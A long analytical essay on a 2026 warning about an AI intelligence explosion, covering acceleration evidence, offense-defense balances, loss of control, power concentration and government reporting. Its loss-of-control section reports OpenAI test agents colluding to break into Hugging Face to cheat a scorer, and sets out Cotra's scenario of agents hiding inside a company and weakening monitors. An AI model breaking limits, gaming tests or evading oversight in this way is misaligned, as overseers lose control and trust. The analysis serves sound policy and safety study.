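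The combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

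People drew very different conclusions from METR's estimate. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks in the way. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

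*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether that progress is self-sustaining. The paper uses a *reproduction number*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly research gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Extra money and chips can make progress fast while the number is below 1, and a feedback loop at half that threshold could double the pace. A loop that has just passed 1 may amplify improvements too slowly for anyone to notice.

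The number of further improvements that each improvement leads to can be above 1 for the industry even if it is below 1 within every company. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 of an improvement there and 0.4 at its rival. Either company's progress would fade if it worked alone. Across both companies, though, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so the process grows. Measurements from inside Anthropic could miss this.

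### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

AI systems have recently become extremely good at mathematics, where people can define problems precisely and check proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. AI systems did more than search for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

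The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI research largely because of this progress. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Smith quotes him as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

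Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and a system can practise both thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. In his reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that its limited ability to learn on the job makes it less productive. But he expects one narrow skill, AI research, to produce more general systems. He imagines that AI could advance as much within a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8 as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

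One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work. If researchers choose badly, an AI system can improve its score without becoming more useful. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that breakthroughs on one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

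Wu's other objection was that progress depends on data, and Patel concedes this too. Patel helped run a study of models' initial training between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate artificial examples. Patel argues that this is ordinary machine-learning research, so AI could automate it as well.

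This answer is reasonable for the data used in initial training, but less so for work that experts find hard to judge. AI research also differs from mathematics in that people can check a proof without training anything, whereas a new training method may need expensive experiments. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can improve suddenly in a field where it was recently weak. They don't show that the improvement would feed back into AI, and they are also what one would expect from the narrow acceleration Cunningham and colleagues describe.

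### Forecasts, and what would change them

Experts' forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the warning, said in May that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

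The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Legg and Erdil could both be right, since an AI with ordinary human abilities might arrive without setting off an explosion.

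Older forecasts may already be out of date. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If AECI tracks effective compute as the ECI does, Anthropic's doubled pace is already a good part of the way to that tripling, although the question was not about one company.

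If the people who expect an explosion are right, Anthropic's progress should rise well above twice its old pace over the next year, and other developers should follow. A pace that levels off, or rises only because companies spend much more, would fit Naam's view better. If time horizons grow tenfold a year through the end of 2027, that would count against the forecast of a slowdown. A return to threefold growth would suggest that reinforcement learning had sped up progress only temporarily.

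Measurements may not settle the matter that quickly, because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Patel's prediction can be tested outside AI research. If he is right, systems that improve at machine learning should soon get better at jobs such as video editing, which he says GPT-6 can't do for him. If the acceleration is narrow, they will prove more theorems and write faster code but remain poor at such work.

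Companies could test the loop directly by randomly assigning some research teams a new model and others the old one. If the new model were 4.5 ECI points better, the teams using it would have to do about twice as much research as the others to meet the published threshold. At the 9% rate, they would do only about 50% more.

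## What harm could a sudden acceleration do?

Chan and colleagues begin with the benefits. Even at today's pace, AI should eventually help deliver medical cures, and an intelligence explosion could bring these forward by years or decades. It could also speed up the development of technologies that hardly exist yet, such as factories that assemble products atom by atom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds two more possible benefits, much longer healthy lives and enough material wealth for everyone to live as billionaires do now.

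An explosion would mostly change when people get these benefits, which matters enormously to anyone who has an incurable disease now. A society that develops AI more slowly can still expect a cure later, but some of the harms that Chan and colleagues fear would be permanent. They describe three dangers: threats that grow faster than defences, loss of control over AI systems, and the erosion of checks on power.

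### Viruses, vaccines and software flaws

An intelligence explosion would also bring forward the risks of advanced AI, including biological attacks, cyber attacks and upheaval in the labour market. Society would have less time to avoid them or adapt. The lost time would matter less if defences sped up equally, but many depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much.

Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

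Designing a vaccine is already the quick part of producing one. Scientists can write the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Suppose that infections double every week and that it takes 20 weeks to test, make and distribute a vaccine. If nothing else slowed the outbreak, it would grow about a millionfold in that time. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would save only a few hours. Cutting the other stages to ten weeks would limit the growth to about a thousandfold, but that takes factories, trials and staff.

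Keeping up with a sudden acceleration would also require committees to act faster. The US drug regulator met to consider Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine for emergency use almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Attackers have other advantages in biology, which the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises from a report by the research organisation RAND. Attacking costs far less than defending. Attackers can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and any engineered variants. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders have more money, better facilities and no need to hide, but these advantages may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. These general tendencies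 don't establish how likely an attack is.

The order in which new capabilities arrive could increase the harm, for instance if AI systems become good at biology before companies have safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, accepts that attackers have the advantage in biology but thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Equipment that disinfects the air, for example, works against many pathogens at once.

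Cyber defence has a better chance of keeping pace, because attackers and defenders both work mostly on computers. AI might even favour the defenders in the end. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of attacks that exploit software flaws. In these models, when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

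Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use about nine flaws that the defenders missed. At 50%, they can use about 25. At 90%, the number falls back to about nine, and at 99% it is about one.

The example assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, but fixing flaws is now the hard part. Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. Seven months after the project began, only 217 of the flaws had been fixed, according to a count reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

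That count leaves out a lot. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, which excludes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Later figures suggest that the share of flaws fixed depends heavily on who owns the code. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In open-source projects, it had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If both sides in the example find 90% of the flaws but defenders fix only 12% of theirs, attackers can still use about 80. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that human organisations could slow down cyber defence, and these figures suggest that the point belonged in the main text.

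A sudden acceleration could also leave people too little time to make good decisions, because AI may not help them think much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the technological change of the last century had happened while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. The effect would be the same if technology moved ten times as fast and people stayed the same. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

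### Losing control of the research

As automation gradually takes people out of AI research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise or fix them. At Anthropic, people already review very little of the work done by AI agents. AI systems can check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. Chan and colleagues also report that recent models have become harder to oversee.

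A sudden acceleration is most dangerous if a system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. An AI system that writes training data or designs tests for its successor could pass on its flaws. The successor would be more capable, so its flaws might be harder to detect, and it would do even more of the work on the next system. A misaligned system might also escape the company's computers and keep running elsewhere, as part of a network that people struggle to shut down. Chan and colleagues write that the consequences could be catastrophic and, at the extreme, include human extinction.

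They illustrate the risk of escape with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally acted outside their assigned task, and many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how an automated scorer marked their test so that they could cheat. The agents realised the attack was unethical and out of bounds, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

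The incident is strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes ignore the limits people set and work together to get around them. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover three questions that matter to any estimate of that risk: whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training. There is a little evidence about a wider pattern. Olson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

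The investigation illustrates the oversight problem. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They say they could not have done the work in the time they had without its help.

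One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating people had seen from AI systems six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of the company and of future AI systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems completely.

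Each step makes the next more plausible, but the Hugging Face incident is evidence only for what the first step requires, a willingness to cooperate and break rules. The "50%" is an impression of how far the behaviour has come, not a probability of takeover. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That is a personal judgement about AI in general, and nobody can derive such a figure from the incident.

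Tighter security would make a repeat less likely, but researchers doubt it would be enough as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### Power without checks

Courts, legislatures, business rivals and foreign armies can restrain a powerful actor only if it can't vastly outthink and outperform them. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would give an actor that advantage.

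Suppose one country's AI research is three months ahead of another's, a modest lead at today's pace. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, it will make as much progress in three months as it would now make in two and a half years. The leader might then be able to find and exploit weaknesses in its rival's military networks faster than the rival could repair them. The rival's research would eventually speed up too, but the leader might act before then.

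A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to act while it still can, through sabotage, threats or an attack. The leading country can foresee this, so it has a reason to hide its progress and hurry. Because both sides act on what they expect, they could end up at war even if they are wrong about how powerful AI will become.

Power could also shift within a country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. If AI systems do more of the state's work, anyone who wants to seize or hold power needs fewer people to cooperate. A small group in a company or government with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade important decision-makers one at a time.

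Solving the control problem would not remove the danger that people use AI to seize power, and could make it worse. An AI system that reliably obeys its operators is safer in most people's hands, but also more useful to someone planning a coup. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence separately from takeover by AI.

There is less direct evidence for this danger than for the other two. Nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into decisive power over a rival state, so the argument depends on how people would respond to incentives. People do respond to such incentives, but states have also lived with large differences in military power without attacking one another.

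### The authors' own doubts

Chan and colleagues say that all these effects are uncertain, and give several reasons why the damage might be smaller. One is that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber security long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This is only partly reassuring, because cyber attacks are one of the threats and AI research may be one of the narrow fields.

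Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because they would still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. This would delay new weapons, but also cures and vaccines. The delays would do little to prevent a loss of control inside an AI company, where almost all the work happens on computers.

AI could also help make AI safe, as in the experiment where Claude agents did better than two human researchers on a problem in supervising AI. It could help people cooperate too. The warning cites a 2024 study in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions. How much safety research benefits will depend on how much computing power companies give it, and its share was small in Anthropic's July figures.

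Finally, rivals might catch up before anyone could exploit a lead. The warning cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small at today's pace but would be large if the leading company sped up tenfold. Wide access also carries a risk, because attackers can use the same models that stop one government or company from dominating everyone else.

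### Do slow institutions protect us?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who study the effects of AI on society, make a much fuller case for the doubt about speed in their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the rate of progress in AI will.

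Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so discovering drugs faster won't help much. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this is the bottleneck, but want to know whether trials could be made faster, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

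In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from history that people adopt new technology decades after its invention in fields where mistakes can kill. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse on real wards than its developer's tests had suggested.

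Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI is close to automating AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result is a reason not to read too much into the AI-written paper that passed review at a workshop, though it applies only to the models they tested.

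In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. But the best answer to Kapoor and colleagues is that institutions are slow, yet many of the dangers don't depend on them. Someone planning a cyber attack doesn't need a hospital's approval or a government contract, and AI companies start using their own systems at once. Slow adoption by the public could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

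If this is right, slow institutions could make an intelligence explosion *more* dangerous, because they would delay vaccines, software repairs and new laws more than they would delay an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they want institutions to change and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They object mostly to treating slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe.

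Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for jobs. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The reply describes biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The need for materials, equipment and practical skill slows attackers down, but they don't have to wait for a whole society to adopt anything.

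Slow adoption would also help protect against the most extreme outcomes. In Cotra's scenario, AI systems can seize hard power only after governments and armies depend on them. A ruler who wants to replace disobedient soldiers with machines needs an army that already uses such machines. Keeping people in key posts could therefore protect against both dangers, but fear of falling behind a rival would push governments to automate those posts sooner.

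## Why might governments have to act before it begins?

A government that wants to keep people in key posts has to commit to this before the pressure to automate those posts becomes too strong. Chan and colleagues think many other safeguards also have to come early. Their paper ends with the sentence that made the headlines: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

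The case for acting early is that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that starts only once dangerous capabilities exist will finish too late. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. During an intelligence explosion, AI could then advance too quickly for lawmakers and the people building the safeguards to keep up.

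The authors don't say how long laws take or how quickly the signs would mount, but their growth model allows a rough check.

### A slow start and a fast finish

Suppose a company fully automates its research today and the paper's published example holds exactly. After *t* months, the speed of progress compared with today's is

1 / (1 − *t*/19)

where 19 is the number of months after which the formula reaches infinity. The table gives the result for several dates. It is arithmetic, not a forecast, and it depends on every doubtful assumption in the model.

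| Months after full automation | Speed of progress, compared with today | Time needed for a year's progress at today's pace | Software quality, compared with day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 times | 8 months | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 2.7 times | 4.4 months | 13 times |
| 15 | 4.8 times | 2.5 months | 54 times |
| 17 | about 10 times | about 5 weeks | about 320 times |

The speed rises by only about half in the first six months, but it doubles between month 15 and month 17. The time left before the formula breaks down is 19 months divided by the current speed, as a multiple of today's. When progress is twice as fast as today, nine and a half months remain, and when it is four times as fast, less than five months remain. Waiting for clearer evidence of acceleration therefore leaves less time to respond.

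Real laws are slow by comparison. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. That is twice as long as the whole timetable. California was much quicker with SB 53, a transparency law for frontier companies, which took effect a year after it was introduced in January 2025. A similar bill introduced in month 6 would take effect in month 18, when progress would be 19 times as fast as today. Even that year understates how long California took, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

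The comparison depends heavily on the model's numbers. If the difference between λ and β is 0.2 instead of 0.39, the 19 months become 35, and the same bill takes effect when progress is only about twice as fast as today. But the legislature would have to introduce it when the pace had risen by just a fifth. If *r* is below 1, progress never runs away and there is no such deadline.

A more sudden start, in which the first doubling took one month, would be easier to notice, but the whole timetable would shrink to about four months.

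Governments can also act much faster than usual when everyone agrees there is an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week, but by then the emergency was obvious. England's first lockdown rules didn't rely on the new act, because ministers already had the powers they needed under a 1984 public health law.

### Would anyone recognise the beginning?

A government needs a clear signal to act at the right moment, and Chan and colleagues have not defined one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to think of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. Mowshowitz treats the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, as a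 separate date.

The warning's last sentence does not clearly distinguish the deadline for starting to prepare from the deadline for acting, which comes much later. In the growth model, progress a year after full automation is still less than three times as fast as today, so a government that already had the necessary powers could presumably still use them.

Current measurements are too imprecise to place a company on such a timetable. The range around METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. In the model, progress reaches the lower figure in less than two months and the higher one in just over twelve, a gap of more than half of the 19 months. Anthropic hasn't fully automated its research, so these times illustrate the size of the error and are not estimates of where the company stands.

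Outside reviews also take time. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, but it covered the risks from models as they stood on 15 July. A delay of nearly four months matters little at today's pace, but in the timetable the pace triples between month 13 and month 17.

Better access might not remove the uncertainty. METR's team saw a lot of private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were still very unsure how to combine it.

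In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a clear trigger point beforehand, such as AI having automated 50% of machine-learning researchers' work. By Amdahl's law, automating half the work can at most double the pace, so AI would probably reach that point well before the fastest part of an explosion.

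Deciding what to count toward the trigger is difficult. Anthropic would be about halfway there if only the 26% of research work that Claude led in August counted, but far past it if everything on which Claude at least collaborated did. Governments would need to settle the definition before anyone had a reason to argue for the one that suited them.

The timetable also leaves out what happens before it starts. Companies hand over their research to AI gradually, so partial automation may give governments years of warning. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are already part of that warning.

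Narayanan goes further and expects no sudden change even as the share of work that Claude leads approaches 100%. A year ago, many people expected an explosion of new software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have now roughly reached that point, and they ship software moderately faster but still need engineers. Narayanan expects the same in research, with AI doing the tasks that people understand well enough to specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

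Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people enough opportunities to oversee the process. The danger is that a company could close the loop and remove those opportunities. Narayanan therefore thinks regulating closed-loop self-improvement is more important and more practical than regulating how much compute a company uses. A closed loop may also be a better signal than speed, since an inspector could probably tell more easily whether people still choose the experiments than whether progress is 1.5 times as fast.

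But even if the run-up is long, governments might face very fast progress before AI does all the research itself. With people still doing a tenth of the work, research could in principle go ten times as fast.

### What can wait for better AI?

If AI is about to become extremely capable, it might seem sensible to leave most problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a strong version of this idea, in which alignment is the only problem worth working on now. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, the argument goes, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to deal with everything else.

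They accept this for some problems. There is little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, except to help patients in the meantime. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late in an explosion, so only a few people need to become experts in it now.

Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use a later, more powerful system to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that system too.

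In some cases the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples:

- **Precedents.** Countries are likely to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so the new rules could still apply when AI makes it possible to exploit resources far from Earth.
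- **Delays.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn the subject. Political terms usually last for years, so whoever holds office when an explosion begins may well hold it throughout.
- **Ignorance of who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.
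- **Bargaining power.** Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

The last two examples suggest that governments could be too late if they wait for an explosion to begin. Countries lose their reason to agree as soon as it becomes clear who is ahead, and researchers lose influence as their employers come to need them less. Both can happen without progress accelerating. An agreement between the United States and China would also need a way to make the promise believable, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard.

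Early work can also determine who gets help from advanced AI. In 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best publicly available models. If that were still true during an intelligence explosion, governments would be making the hardest decisions with worse advice than the companies they were trying to regulate.

### Is the explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

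Smith increasingly doubts that the AI safety debate should focus on an intelligence explosion. Almost every discussion of the subject that Smith hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to stop it from causing an explosion.

Smith has in mind a more abrupt event than the one in the paper. He illustrates it with the science fiction of Vernor Vinge, in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly after it reaches a certain level. In the paper's example, AI takes well over a year to become even ten times as fast at improving itself.

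That example gives Smith's doubt some support. If AI becomes dangerous at the level that software reaches after 17 months, steady progress would produce the same danger only about two years later. The Hugging Face attack happened without an intelligence explosion. So even a government that finds the whole theory unconvincing has good reason to prepare, whatever the value of *r*.

Speed itself still matters. Ord argues that larger jumps from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. With steady progress, governments could respond to early accidents and correct rules that didn't work. They would still have to prepare for much the same dangers without an explosion, but they would have a better chance of recovering from a late start.

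### Preparing a power without using it

Chan and colleagues mention that acting early could delay progress and lead to the abuse of new powers. Lawmakers can also write rules for the wrong technology. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. If the law had passed faster, it might have left out the systems people now worry about most.

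These drawbacks are smaller if a government prepares powers in advance and uses them only when the evidence calls for it, which is largely what Chan and colleagues propose. A government could, for example, give a regulator the authority to pause certain research without ordering a pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door. They describe *if-then commitments*, under which a company or government agrees on measures that take effect only if a test reveals, say, a dangerous new capability. Designing and running the tests costs money, but development need not slow down unless the condition is met.

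The research organisation RAND recommends a similar approach for the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which is to spend money now to keep options open because nobody knows which will be best. The strategy includes technology for verifying possible agreements, regulatory expertise and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. RAND wants to secure an advantage for the United States as well as humanity's survival, so some of those options could add to the rivalry that Chan and colleagues want to reduce.

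Governments could act sooner if they already had the legal power to intervene. Suppose two governments both decide to intervene when progress has become twice as fast, which happens after nine and a half months in the growth model. One has this power and needs two months to confirm the evidence and act, so it intervenes when progress is about 2.5 times as fast as today. The other has to pass a law first, which takes a year. The law takes effect after 21 and a half months, when the model's formula no longer applies.

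Governments can't keep every measure in reserve until an acceleration begins. They need earlier measurements to recognise one, so companies would have to start reporting now. Officials must also be willing to use their powers while the evidence is still ambiguous, and they need something useful to do with the time they gain. Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and thinks any good plan must also work if it takes longer.

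According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano believes that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If that estimate is right, a power that takes governments a year to create would come too late, even if they started today.

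## How could governments see what happens inside the companies?

A government that has prepared emergency powers needs to know when to use them, and most of the evidence is inside a few companies. Users complain about faults in released models, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but a model that only a company's staff use gets none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal models can be riskier than the public versions. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change the company's code or start training runs.

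Companies also choose what to publish, and they have reasons to overstate or understate how much they have automated. High figures impress customers and recruits, while low ones may keep regulators away. Outsiders who see only the published figure can't tell which motive shaped it. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute used for their main training runs in 2024. Even METR had to publish its study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

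### What companies would report

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Officials would use them to judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, notice when one begins, and check whether people still control the research.

In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics and listed the flaws of each. Chan and Hilary Greaves worked on both that paper and the September one. The table gives the main items on the September list, with flaws taken mostly from the March paper.

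| What companies would report | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | How far automation has gone | The last few per cent may matter most |
| Pace of efficiency gains | Whether AI software is improving faster than before | Some gains come from bigger training runs |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI labour | Whether AI is replacing researchers, and whether compute is holding research back | The share spent on compute also rises with chip prices |
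| Who approves wider internal deployment | Whether people still make the important decisions | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Incidents involving internal AI systems | How often AI systems work against the company | Systems may hide what they do |

Governments could track the share of research done by AI, though the most important changes in it could look small. By Amdahl's law, automating the last few per cent can speed up research enormously. The number of researchers is a poor substitute, because a company may keep hiring as long as people can do something that AI can't. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time might work better, though staff may object to the surveillance. It would be strong evidence of automation if researchers wrote less code and spent more of the day checking AI's work.

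Efficiency has doubled if a company needs half as much compute as a year ago to reach the same test score. Officials would look for gains that stay unusually large. But a company might have to train extra models just to measure efficiency, and the measure doesn't show how good the best model is. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall sharply while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

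The March paper suggests tracking spending through the *capital share*, a company's research compute costs divided by its total research spending. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 86%, even though AI has replaced nobody. The company would also have to report how much compute goes to training, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Economists need the same breakdown to estimate *r*.

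A company could list what the AI systems it uses internally are allowed to do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them, so Chan and colleagues also proposed a short survey after each major decision, covering, for example, whether AI had suggested the options and whether people had adopted its recommendation unchanged.

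Incident counts are hard to interpret, because a rise can mean worse behaviour or better detection. A test called *oversight red-teaming* would help. Researchers set up a copy of the company's working environment, instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments there, and count how often the monitors catch it. If the monitors catch half of these attempts, 20 incidents detected in the company's real work suggest about 40 attempts. The correction is rough, since a system that misbehaves unprompted may act differently from one following instructions.

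Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes them for not including a level at which governments should intervene. The paper also points out that none of the metrics Anthropic has published measures whether its staff still understand the research, and they can hardly oversee it if they don't.

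Governments might collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could hide a sharp speedup at a single company. If progress triples at one of six equally large companies and stays the same at the others, the industry average rises by only a third.

### Reports, evaluations and resident inspectors

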